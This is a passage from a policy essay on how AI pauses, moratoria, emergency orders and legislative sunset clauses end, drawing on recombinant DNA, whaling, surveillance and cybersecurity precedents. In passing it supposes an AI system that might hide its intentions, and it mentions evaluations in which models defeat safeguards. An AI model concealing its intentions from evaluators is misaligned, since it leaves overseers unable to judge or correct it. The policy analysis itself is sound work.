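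The draft is stricter about ending a military strike than about ending the halt. A country that attacked a data centre to prevent someone from building superintelligence would have to publish its conditions for stopping and commit to stopping once they were met. The same requirement could apply to the halt. The drafters could leave the conditions for ending it open but require the first review conference to vote on a published set.

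MIRI's draft treaty would let a country leave on 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. Finke wants a member to be able to leave quickly if an outsider is catching up. Under MIRI's draft, the other members would use the year to make sure that the departing country could not build superintelligence. That country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face sanctions or force afterwards. Signing MIRI's treaty would therefore come close to a permanent commitment, while a government might sign Finke's agreement as an experiment.

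Scher and colleagues defend the long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They argue that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, whereas leaders could shorten a long one. But both the United States and China would have to agree to shorten it, and a government that was behind in AI might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

A cap on computing power would not freeze AI by itself, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability. By one estimate, the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, which is a factor of 3^5, or 243, over five years. At the end of Finke's five-year term, a run of 10^24 operations could then produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 operations today, which is above the American coverage threshold. The restriction would have loosened by that much without any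 vote to relax it. For this reason, MIRI's draft also restricts research on algorithms, which limits scientific freedom much more, and lets the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds, subject to a veto.

### When developers pause themselves

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers evaluate their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its maker would stop training and deploying it and similar models, and other developers would do the same. They would all resume once they had analysed the danger and reached certain safety thresholds.

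Alaga and Schuett describe the danger threshold and the safety threshold as counterparts, but suggest setting the safety threshold higher. Work on a model might resume only after the model passes harder and more varied tests than those it failed. Suppose Heron triggers a pause by getting past the safeguards of a simulated power company in 10% of attempts. If work could resume at 9.9%, a slightly luckier test would end the pause without any change in the model. Requiring a rate below 2% on two different networks would make that unlikely.

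The proposal contains no numbers of this kind. Alaga and Schuett expect the decision to resume to require a holistic judgement and some discretion, so the important question is whose discretion. They describe four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing under public pressure | Each developer |
| Contract among developers | The developers together |
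| One auditor for all the developers | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator, advised by the auditor |

They think the shared auditor is close to the best balance between what would benefit society and what might happen. Letting each developer decide when to restart is the weakest arrangement, because companies whose own models had not failed would want to restart first. An agreement among competitors to stop and restart together might violate antitrust law.

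The pauses of 2026 were of the weakest kind. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After further incidents in September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, according to the Associated Press.

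OpenAI's condition for ending its pause was being "confident," which only OpenAI could judge, so a rival that wanted to pause alongside it would not have known what to wait for. When OpenAI resumed frontier training, the outside reviewers had not verified the repairs it said it had made. The company could have listed in advance the faults it needed to fix and asked the reviewers to confirm each repair, without revealing how to exploit the faults.

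Companies can also rewrite their own conditions. Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, so it could have ended a pause by improving them. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that pledge, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Whether it pauses at all can now depend on how far behind its rivals are.

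Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors and may not make the world any safer. This is also the best argument for pauses that bind everyone. The August pause shows that a company may stop some work for a few weeks without such a pledge, at least when its own security is at stake, but it is much less likely to stop for a year.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

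Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office covers Section 8 in a paragraph, but the details of how an order ends are in the bill text (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026).

The Secretary must find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The finding must be in writing and give its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, officials must apply them and attach the result. The Secretary must also consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not have to follow the advice.

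An order against Heron could run as follows:

1. On day 0, the Secretary serves a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Heron's maker normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger is too urgent for that, it gets the chance promptly afterwards.
2. By day 10, the company may ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
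3. The provisional order lapses on day 45, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. The Secretary cannot issue another one on the same facts.
4. While the provisional order is still in force, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires the full finding and lasts 90 days.
5. The Secretary may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, making a new finding each time on the facts as they then stand.

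If the final order began on day 45, it would expire on day 135 unless the Secretary renewed it. A company can make the provisional order end sooner by asking for a hearing immediately. If it asked on day 1 and got its answer on day 31, the provisional order would lapse on day 38.

Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order if the company meets those criteria, or if lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. The company can apply for rescission at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. Anthropic had no such list of criteria in June 2026.

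Suppose the order requires Heron's release once a government laboratory finds that its safeguards block 99% of attempts at a certain attack. The company trains a better filter and passes, but researchers have meanwhile discovered a different attack. The Secretary must still rescind the order because the company has met its condition. However, the new attack is a materially different fact that could justify a new provisional order, so the public does not have to rely on an outdated test.

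The bill doesn't require the criteria to be measurable. An order could be set to end "when the risk has been adequately addressed", which would leave Heron's maker with little idea of what it must do to have the order lifted. Congress could require orders to specify a test and the required result for each criterion where a test exists, and to name who will judge the other criteria.

Except on constitutional claims, no judge could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. For up to 45 days, the company's only hearing would be before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose. Once the order was final, a federal court in Washington could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. Anthropic's draft bill would instead put review by a judge first.

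A company could probably survive 45 days, though a rival might release a competing model in that time. The larger risk is that the bill allows unlimited renewals. An official could keep Heron off the market for three years with about a dozen of them. Each would need a new written finding, which the Secretary would have to publish, with redactions, and send to Congress within three days. The company could also challenge each renewal in court, and by the third year it would be hard to justify calling the danger "impending".

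The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not provisional orders or refusals to lift an order. Congress would get a copy of every order, including provisional ones.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed for that reason in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. An agency could still restrict a model for a different reason, so a determined administration might choose one with fewer conditions. Possible use by foreign military intelligence, for example, was one of the legal grounds for the June 2026 export controls.

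### How three earlier moratoria ended, or didn't

In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new organisms from spreading. The group also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California the following February. Scientists there agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to its estimated risk, but they kept a prohibition on some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, as Scher and colleagues recount.

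The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted about seven months. It ended quickly partly because the biologists had scheduled a meeting to discuss it, and partly because they could contain risky organisms without first proving them safe, by using sealed laboratories and weakened strains that were unlikely to survive outside. Frontier AI has partial equivalents, such as isolated computers, but developers make money by connecting their models to the world. The biologists at Asilomar also wanted to resume their own research, and AI developers would have a similar conflict of interest if they wrote the condition for lifting a pause on their own work.

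In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy on such gain-of-function research. Officials adopted a review framework and lifted the pause in December 2017.

This condition resembles the one in the Sanders-Casar pause because both depend on whether officials have finished a procedure. Anyone could check that the framework existed, but its existence did not prove that the experiments had become safer or that reviewers would make good decisions. The argument continued, and in May 2025 President Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at least until officials had completed another policy.

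The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. By 1990 at the latest, it was to assess the effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits. The date passed and the limits stayed at zero. In 1994, the Commission accepted its scientists' formula for calculating sustainable catches, but its members never agreed on the inspection rules meant to go with it. Changing the limits required the agreement of three-quarters of the voting members, and many of them opposed whaling however many whales there were.

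The International Whaling Commission had a date for reviewing its moratorium on commercial whaling and a way to calculate a safe catch, but neither ended the moratorium because members still had to vote to allow whaling. Some whaling countries stopped waiting. Norway, which had formally objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the Commission in 2019 to do the same. A country that stopped waiting for an AI pause to end could do much more harm to everyone else than one that resumed whaling.

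The 1982 whaling moratorium protected whales for longer than its supporters could have promised at the time, so opponents of whaling could fairly say it worked. But the whaling countries had reason to feel misled if they expected the review to be about whale stocks. If supporters of an AI pause would want it to continue even after researchers solved alignment, perhaps because of unemployment, they should include that concern in the lifting condition from the start. Otherwise, the next government they ask to join will be right to doubt the terms.

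### Should the test come first?

People who want a lifting condition before a pause begins have an argument roughly like this:

1. Nobody can strictly prove that a new AI system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions.
2. If a pause has no agreed test, its defenders can always ask for more proof.
3. Therefore, a pause without a test may never end, even if the risk falls to a level that most people would accept.

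The third step may not happen, and the precedents differ. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended within a year without a precise test. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany began a three-month suspension of an extension to its nuclear plants' operating lives. Before the suspension ended, the government decided to phase out nuclear power altogether. A fixed period doesn't guarantee that a pause will be short, because a legislature can replace it with something longer.

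A long AI pause would become harder to maintain. As chips and algorithms improved, smaller groups could train dangerous models on cheaper equipment, so governments would need to monitor more people. Unused chips and ideas would accumulate, so capabilities might jump when the pause ended, and fear of that jump could become a reason to extend it. Meanwhile, people would go without whatever medicines and wealth better AI might have brought.

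Supporters of a long halt reply that the length of a pause should be left open because the size of the danger is uncertain. They can add that leaders are free to end the pause whenever they are satisfied, with or without a formula. On the costs, Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that governments impose strict rules on risks hundreds of times less likely. Anyone who accepts the 10% figure has a strong reason to begin a pause. But to end it responsibly, leaders would need a way to find out that the figure had fallen to 0.1%, and this argument doesn't provide one.

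An early test may measure the wrong thing. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for lifting a pause, the pause would have ended while the safeguards could still be defeated.

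Companies would also have billions of dollars at stake in the test, so they would work on passing it whether or not that made their models safer. If a company met the condition while scientists were still alarmed, a government that had promised to lift the restrictions could break its promise, which would make the next agreement harder to reach, or lift the restrictions and hope the scientists were wrong.

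Advocates of an early test can answer most of this by treating the test as a minimum. Signatories could agree that nobody will resume until a model survives a month of open public attack, while allowing a named council to extend the pause if it identifies a specific remaining danger and publishes its reasons. They could also raise the cap in steps, as Finke envisages, and lower it again if something went wrong. A mistake at the first step would then do less damage than a mistake in ending the whole agreement. But giving the council more freedom to find new dangers would make it harder for anyone to rely on the test.

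An early test and automatic expiry are easiest to justify when the restriction covers one model. The Secretary who suspends Heron knows the alleged danger and can usually describe what would remove it. The burden falls on one company, and the official who imposed the restriction should have to keep justifying it. The FRONTIER Act gets this mostly right, though it should require more definite criteria and earlier access to a judge.

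A general pause is different because its supporters fear systems that nobody has built, and they don't yet know which tests would detect the danger. Finke's two-stage approach suits that uncertainty better than a number chosen on the first day, provided the agreement has a better fallback. For example, the agreement could require the new organization to publish draft tests within two years, which would give researchers three years to look for flaws in them. If the signatories could not agree after five years, a simple majority could extend the pause for two more, and any extension after that would need two-thirds. No single government could then end the pause by refusing to agree, and a shrinking minority could not keep it going for decades.

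The United States and China might each reject a system in which other countries could outvote them. A treaty between those two alone would need a different rule for when they disagree about ending the pause, and no such rule is neutral. If the pause ends by default, the government more eager to build controls the outcome, and if it continues, the more cautious one does.

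## How sunset clauses work, and what has happened when laws expired

A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters assemble the votes to renew it, so its opponents win if the legislature deadlocks. Without the clause, opponents would need the votes to repeal it.

Suppose Congress passes a frontier licensing law, and five years later 55 senators want to keep it and 45 want to end it. If the law is permanent, it stays in force, because 45 senators can't repeal it. If it has a five-year sunset, it will probably expire, because renewing it would take 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

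The first US Congress debated whether a law on import duties should expire. Some members thought an expiry date was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that without one, the president or a single chamber could block the repeal, according to Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007). With an expiry date, the president or a single chamber can instead block the law's renewal.

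### What expires, and what survives

A legislature can put an expiry date on a whole statute, an agency, one power or an individual licence, and each choice would have very different consequences for Heron.

| What expires | Consequence for Heron |
|---|---|
| The licensing statute | The company can release Heron without a licence |
| The licensing authority | If the ban on unlicensed models remains, nobody can license Heron, so it stays off the market |
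| The authority's emergency power | Heron still needs a licence, but the authority can't suspend it at short notice |
| Heron's own licence | The company must renew it or stop, while other developers carry on |

The expiry of an agency is the easiest of these to get wrong. A legislator who wanted to free developers from regulation might abolish the licensing authority, but if the law still required a license, every developer would have to stop because no one could issue one.

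Drafters also need to deal with cases that are still under way when a law expires. They can do this with a savings provision, which keeps part of the law in force. The US Bankruptcy Act of 1800 was meant to last about five years, but it allowed officials to finish bankruptcies already in progress when it expired. Under a general federal law, people now remain liable for penalties they incurred under a temporary statute after it expires, unless that statute says otherwise. Under this rule, Heron's maker could still be fined if it released the model without a licence in the last month of the law, but not if it waited until the next month.

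That general law preserves old penalties but doesn't create new duties. If the authority had licensed Heron on condition that the company guard the model's weights and report incidents, those conditions could end with the statute even though the model was still in use. To keep them in force, drafters would have to write that into the law.

Individual licences often have better protection against delay than statutes do. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company that applies in time to renew a federal licence for a continuing activity can keep operating until the agency decides, but no such rule extends a statute when Congress is late to renew it.

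### Why make a law temporary?

When a temporary law comes up for renewal, legislators know more than they did when they passed it. Gersen argues that this makes temporary laws attractive when the first decision has a good chance of being wrong, especially for newly recognized risks. After a frightening event, people tend to overestimate the danger and demand action. A temporary law lets legislators respond without committing themselves for decades. Gersen also expects lobbyists to be more honest when they know they will have to face legislators again. If Heron's maker told Congress that licensing would drive it out of business, legislators could check five years later whether it had.

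Gersen acknowledges that people may also underestimate a danger before it has hurt anyone. A sunset could then end a law while the danger was still growing, because no one had been hurt yet.

Expiry also gives the legislature more control over the officials it empowers. A president may veto the repeal of a law that gave his administration new powers, but he can't veto Congress's failure to renew it. *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses in Relation to Constitutional Authority* (2020) considers sunsets that end a transferred power unless the legislature authorizes it again. Alexander Hamilton made a related argument for the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, saying it would require legislators to vote publicly on keeping an army and give the opposition a regular chance to warn people about it.

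In *The Innovation State* (2015), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás recommends temporary rules for new technologies. She favours experimenting to help innovation when regulators are unsure which rule is best, but not when they are unsure whether the technology endangers health or safety. Her argument therefore gives more support to an expiry date for a compute threshold than to one for the whole system of protection against catastrophe.

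Supporters of a bill may also accept a sunset to win over opponents. Gersen gives a way to value this concession. If a law produces a benefit *v* every year forever, and a benefit next year is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now, the law is worth *v*/(1 − δ) today. The same formula works for costs. A developer that expects licensing to cost it $10 million a year, with δ = 0.95, would value the burden of a permanent law at $200 million. If the law were certain to end after five years, the burden would be about $45 million. But if the developer expected a 90% chance of renewal every five years, the burden would be about $149 million, so the sunset would remove only about a quarter of it.

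A sunset clause is thus a small concession when everyone expects Congress to renew the law. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested whether people treat sunsets as a concession at all. They gave 1,639 American adults descriptions of laws on drug overdoses or Medicaid patients' health. Some versions had no sunset, some had a fixed expiration date, and some would expire depending on the results of an evaluation. They also varied whether the law leaned liberal, conservative or neither.

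Sunsets did not raise support overall. Liberals became more willing to accept conservative laws that had a sunset, but conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal laws. The participants were ordinary adults reading about bills, whereas legislators can trade one clause for another. Earlier research that Underhill and Ayres cite suggested that bills with sunsets were more likely to pass. That doesn't show that the sunsets helped, since sponsors may add them to bills already close to passing.

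### What repeated renewal costs

Every renewal means more hearings, negotiation and lobbying. Gersen doubts that temporary laws necessarily take more effort overall, because opponents can wait for a short temporary law to expire but may spend years trying to repeal a permanent one. But the work of renewal is concentrated in the year the law expires, and the legislature can't choose a quieter time for it.

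Uncertainty about renewal can also distort the evaluation of a law. If the law requires expensive changes and companies expect it to expire, they may do as little as possible. Heron's maker would have little reason to build a $300 million secure data centre for a law with two years left to run. An evaluator might then find that licensing had hardly improved security and recommend letting the law expire, even though a permanent law would have worked.

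Even good evidence may not affect the vote. Kysar (2011) disputes the claim in *Lasting Legislation* that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In Gersen's examples, Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring, but let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Kouroutakis and Ranchordas find in *Snoozing Democracy* that temporary emergency measures often outlast the emergency.

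Legislators can also use a sunset to disguise how much a law is likely to cost. The 2017 tax law officially cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, but would have cost $2.2 trillion without its expiry dates, according to a budget watchdog that Underhill and Ayres cite. The watchdog expected Congress to extend the cuts, and in 2025 Congress made most of the expiring income tax cuts permanent.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the temporary law than on the permanent policy that would apply if it expired, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy. If no rules would apply after a frontier licence expired, developers who disliked it could simply wait, but they might lobby for renewal if they would otherwise face 50 different state laws.

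### Expiry with a review attached

Since 1977, Texas has given most of its agencies an expiry date, usually twelve years away. Before that date, staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, whose members are mostly legislators, study the agency and publish recommendations. The commission holds public hearings, and the legislature then decides whether to continue the agency. By the commission's count, the legislature has abolished around 40 agencies outright and merged around 50 more into other bodies. Most agencies survive, often with changes to their powers or management.

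Texas does real evaluation. The expiry date helps by forcing a vote on the results, but the state also pays permanent staff to do the work. About half the American states adopted sunset laws after 1976, and many soon lost interest because the reviews burdened agencies and committees without producing much. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* also treats proper reviews as central to whether sunsets in emergency laws work.

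The Texas process can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the agency. In 2017, the legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor had used the renewal as leverage to get a special session on other issues, including a bill about public toilets. Legislators renewed the board in that session. If they had not, state law would have given the board up to a year to wind up its business, so Texas would not immediately have lost its ability to license doctors.

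Congress has used a different kind of review for drug regulation. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees to fund reviews of their drugs. The power to collect fees expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times, most recently until 30 September 2027.

Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, holds public meetings and sends the result to Congress. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the agency now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review, and 90% of priority applications within six. Its public annual reports show whether it met these goals. The goals are measurable conditions like those a licensing law might set, but they apply to the regulator instead of the applicant.

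The renewals have produced regular evaluation, but mainly of review speed, which is what the companies pay for. A ten-month target does not measure whether the FDA made the right decision. The companies also negotiate from a strong position, because their fees now supply well over half the money for drug review and neither side wants the agency to lose its reviewers. In 2022, the president signed the renewal on the last day of the old authority.

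Only the fees would have expired. The ban on selling unapproved drugs is permanent, so a company that disliked regulation would have gained nothing from a lapse and would have waited longer for approval. An AI licensing law could copy this by making the licence requirement permanent and the authority's fees temporary. Renewing the fees would force a regular discussion of how well the authority was working, but Congress would never have to reconsider whether licensing was a good idea.

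### Expiry by deadlock

Three American surveillance powers expired on 15 March 2020. They let investigators obtain business records, keep wiretapping a suspect who changed phones, and monitor a suspected foreign terrorist with no known link to a group. The House had passed a bill to renew them, and in May the Senate passed an amended version by 80 votes to 16. President Trump then threatened a veto, the House abandoned its vote, and the two chambers never agreed on a text.

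Both chambers had therefore voted to renew the powers in some form, and no vote to end them had passed. A savings provision let investigators keep using the powers in investigations begun before the deadline and for offences committed before it, so the practical effect of the expiry grew as old cases closed.

The powers over business records and changing phones came from the Patriot Act of 2001. About half of that act's surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress added the power over suspects with no known link to a group in a separate law in 2004. It briefly extended the expiring powers, then made most of them permanent in March 2006, but kept these three temporary. Congress renewed the three several times with little change, let them lapse for about a day in June 2015, and then renewed them in a law that ended the government's bulk collection of phone records.

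That 2015 reform is good evidence for sunsets, but the information behind it came from Edward Snowden's leaks two years earlier and a recent court ruling that the programme was unlawful. The expiry date set a deadline, without which Congress might have delayed the reform for longer.

The federal chemical security programme lapsed more abruptly. Since 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) had required plants with dangerous chemicals to protect against terrorism. On 25 July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick approval in the Senate, and the programme's authority lapsed a few days later.

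Officials could no longer require about 3,200 high-risk plants to follow their security plans. They stopped inspecting the plants and checking workers' names against the terrorist watch list. The agency estimated that it had been carrying out about 160 inspections and checking about 9,000 names a month. Other plants no longer had to tell the government when they acquired dangerous chemicals, so officials gradually lost track of where those chemicals were. Some plants probably kept up their protections voluntarily. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the programme.

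Hardly anyone in Congress had voted for this gap, and it did not settle whether the programme had been worth its cost. There has been no major attack since then, but that is weak evidence because such attacks were already rare.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The best-documented recent lapse is that of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which protects companies instead of restricting them. It shields companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyberattack with each other or the government. It also exempts what they share from public disclosure and limits how regulators can use it, as Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explains.

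Congress gave the law ten years. Its recent history runs as follows:

- On 30 September 2025 it expired, and it stayed expired through a 43-day government shutdown.
- On 12 November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* (2025).
- It lapsed again at the end of January, as CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) notes, until a spending law signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September.
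- A stopgap funding law signed on 2 September extended it to 11 December 2026.

The February renewal changed only the expiry date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026). In less than five months, Congress had both let the law lapse by accident and renewed it without revision.

Hardly anyone in the dispute seems to want the law to end. The Trump administration has pushed for a long renewal, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026), and a House committee voted unanimously for one. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has again been the obstacle. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies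 to restrict speech. The expiry date gave him leverage over a separate issue, much as the Texas deadline had given the lieutenant governor.

The damage is harder to establish. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share information about cyber threats, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, and said the fight over renewal had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to plan.

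The companies in Daniel's alliance already had staff, contracts and habits for sharing, so the effects of a lapse may have appeared there last. *After the sunset* argues more generally that a temporary law can keep affecting behaviour after it expires. Such habits might protect the public through a short gap, but they would be less reliable in a long one, or where the law had required something that companies disliked doing.

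One Senate bill would have made the legal protections retroactive to cover the 2025 gap. Retroactive protection would help companies that had shared warnings and feared lawsuits, but not companies that never received a warning because another firm's lawyers had advised against sharing it.

MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House has passed an extension to 2035, with updates for AI, as part of its annual defence bill, and that 35 business groups asked Congress in November to keep it in the final text. The law's future was still uncertain in early December. It was due to expire on 11 December along with most government funding, and IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* (2026) reported that legislators had no funding deal, partly because they disagreed about paying for the war with Iran. If the law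 survives until January, Paul will no longer be committee chair, because his party will lose control of the Senate that month.

When many laws share an expiry date, legislators have little time to examine any of them. Transport, farm and health programmes also faced deadlines at the end of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). In another case, Congress held hearings early in the year on reforming the law that lets the Environmental Protection Agency charge chemical companies fees, then postponed the reforms and extended the fees to 11 December, as Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) describes.

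### How much five cases can support

These cases are not a random sample. People remember the chemical security programme and CISA 2015 because they lapsed, while laws that Congress renewed or sensibly allowed to expire attract less attention. The same senator was central to both lapses, so they may be due as much to him as to how sunsets work. A drafter therefore can't use the three deadlocks in these five cases to estimate how likely an AI law is to lapse.

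A single case can still disprove a general claim. The 409 to 1 vote on chemical security shows that overwhelming support in one chamber doesn't guarantee renewal. The tax credit shows that scheduling a vote doesn't guarantee that legislators will consider the evidence, and Texas shows that a state can combine expiry dates with serious evaluation.

None of the cases shows what would have happened without a sunset. Texas might have abolished some of those agencies anyway, and Congress might have changed the surveillance law in 2015 after the court ruling. Comparisons across many states help a little. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarizes a statistical study he co-wrote, which associates sunsets for agencies with the most consistent economic gains. Sunsets for individual rules helped only when the rules would lapse by default and legislators really reviewed them. But states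 that take sunset reviews seriously may also be better governed in other ways, and economic gains are weak evidence of how well a law prevents rare disasters.

The idea that renewal depends on what happens if a law expires fits these cases fairly well. Nearly everyone found losing the FDA's reviewers unacceptable, and Congress renewed the fees that fund them each time. The lapse of CISA 2015 was also unpopular, but one well-placed senator was willing to tolerate it. A drafter should therefore ask how many people support the law, who could block its renewal, and what that person would gain from waiting.

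For a frontier licence, the length of a gap might matter less than what happened during it. Companies that stopped sharing information about cyber threats in October 2025 could start again in November. But if a licensing statute lapsed for the same six weeks and Heron's maker published the model's weights, nobody could recall the copies after Congress restored the law. A legislature that wanted an expiry date could reduce this danger by adding a wind-down year, as Texas does for its agencies. The authority would accept no new responsibilities after the expiry date, but the ban on releasing unlicensed models and the authority's power to license models would continue for twelve more months. The law's opponents would still see it end if Congress did nothing, but a year later.

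## Expiry and review dates in AI legislation

Members of Congress have disagreed about which parts of an AI law should expire. A Senate bill of 2025 would end a federal testing programme after seven years. A House draft of June 2026 would have kept its duties on developers indefinitely but lifted its restrictions on state laws after three years. The bill that replaced it in July has no expiry date for either.

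### A testing programme that ends after seven years

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate as S. 2938, would create a testing programme that ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The programme's stated purpose is to give Congress data from real tests before it decides how to regulate. The Energy Department would have to start the programme within 90 days of enactment. Within 360 days, it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. It would update the plan at least once a year.

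A sunset clause suits an experiment because someone should eventually decide what to do with the results. By the time the programme expired, Congress would have the first plan and about six updates. But the first plan might rest on only nine months of tests, and Congress wouldn't have to vote on any version. If Congress acted on none of them, the programme would end with no replacement.

The bill may also leave a ban in place after the programme it depends on has expired. The programme ends after seven years, but the ban on deploying a model without taking part in it has no end date. Read literally, the bill would keep Heron off the market from the eighth year, because its maker couldn't take part in a programme that no longer existed. A judge would probably rule that the duty to take part had ended with the programme, but adding a sentence to the bill to say so would remove the doubt.

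### Preemption with and without a time limit

The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have preempted any state or local law that specifically targeted the development of AI models. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, only the preemption would have expired after three years. Developers' duties to publish safety frameworks and hire IVOs had no expiry date. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have licensed the IVOs, but only for 2027 to 2029. Congress would therefore have had to discuss CAISI's budget at about the time the preemption ended, although CAISI could also have charged fees.

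DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan, who sponsored the draft, wrote that AI policy could be "built to last" only if both parties wrote it. The three-year limit looks like a concession to people who wanted states to keep regulating. A year earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

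Despite the concession, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze in a letter, predicting that the technology industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

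The FRONTIER Act, introduced that July, narrowed the restriction and dropped the time limit. Section 9 restricts state law only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and leaves states free to protect minors, regulate the people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. In the U.S. House text, section 9 has no expiry date, and no other section ends the statute or developers' duties under it. Only smaller items lapse, such as emergency orders and the disclosure statement that each large developer must renew every year to keep operating its models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws among those the bill would displace.

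Some critics still have the June draft in mind. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who signed the letter, told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports this as criticism of the "Frontier AI Act", but the three-year term was in the June draft. Fiefia's objection applies more strongly to a restriction with no end date.

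Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn section 9 into "floor preemption", which spares state laws that are more protective. Accounts of the outline mention no expiry date, and Trahan has not yet released the full text. Deciding which law is more protective may be difficult. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while a Utah bill that failed this year would have given them 15 days. If a state adopted the 15-day deadline but also required reports of near misses, its law would be weaker on timing but stronger on coverage. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide.

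All these clauses may change again. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership that month, is drafting a testing and auditing bill that sets its own minimum standards, and would reject one that treats federal standards as a maximum, according to Broadband Breakfast.

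### A threshold that can only rise

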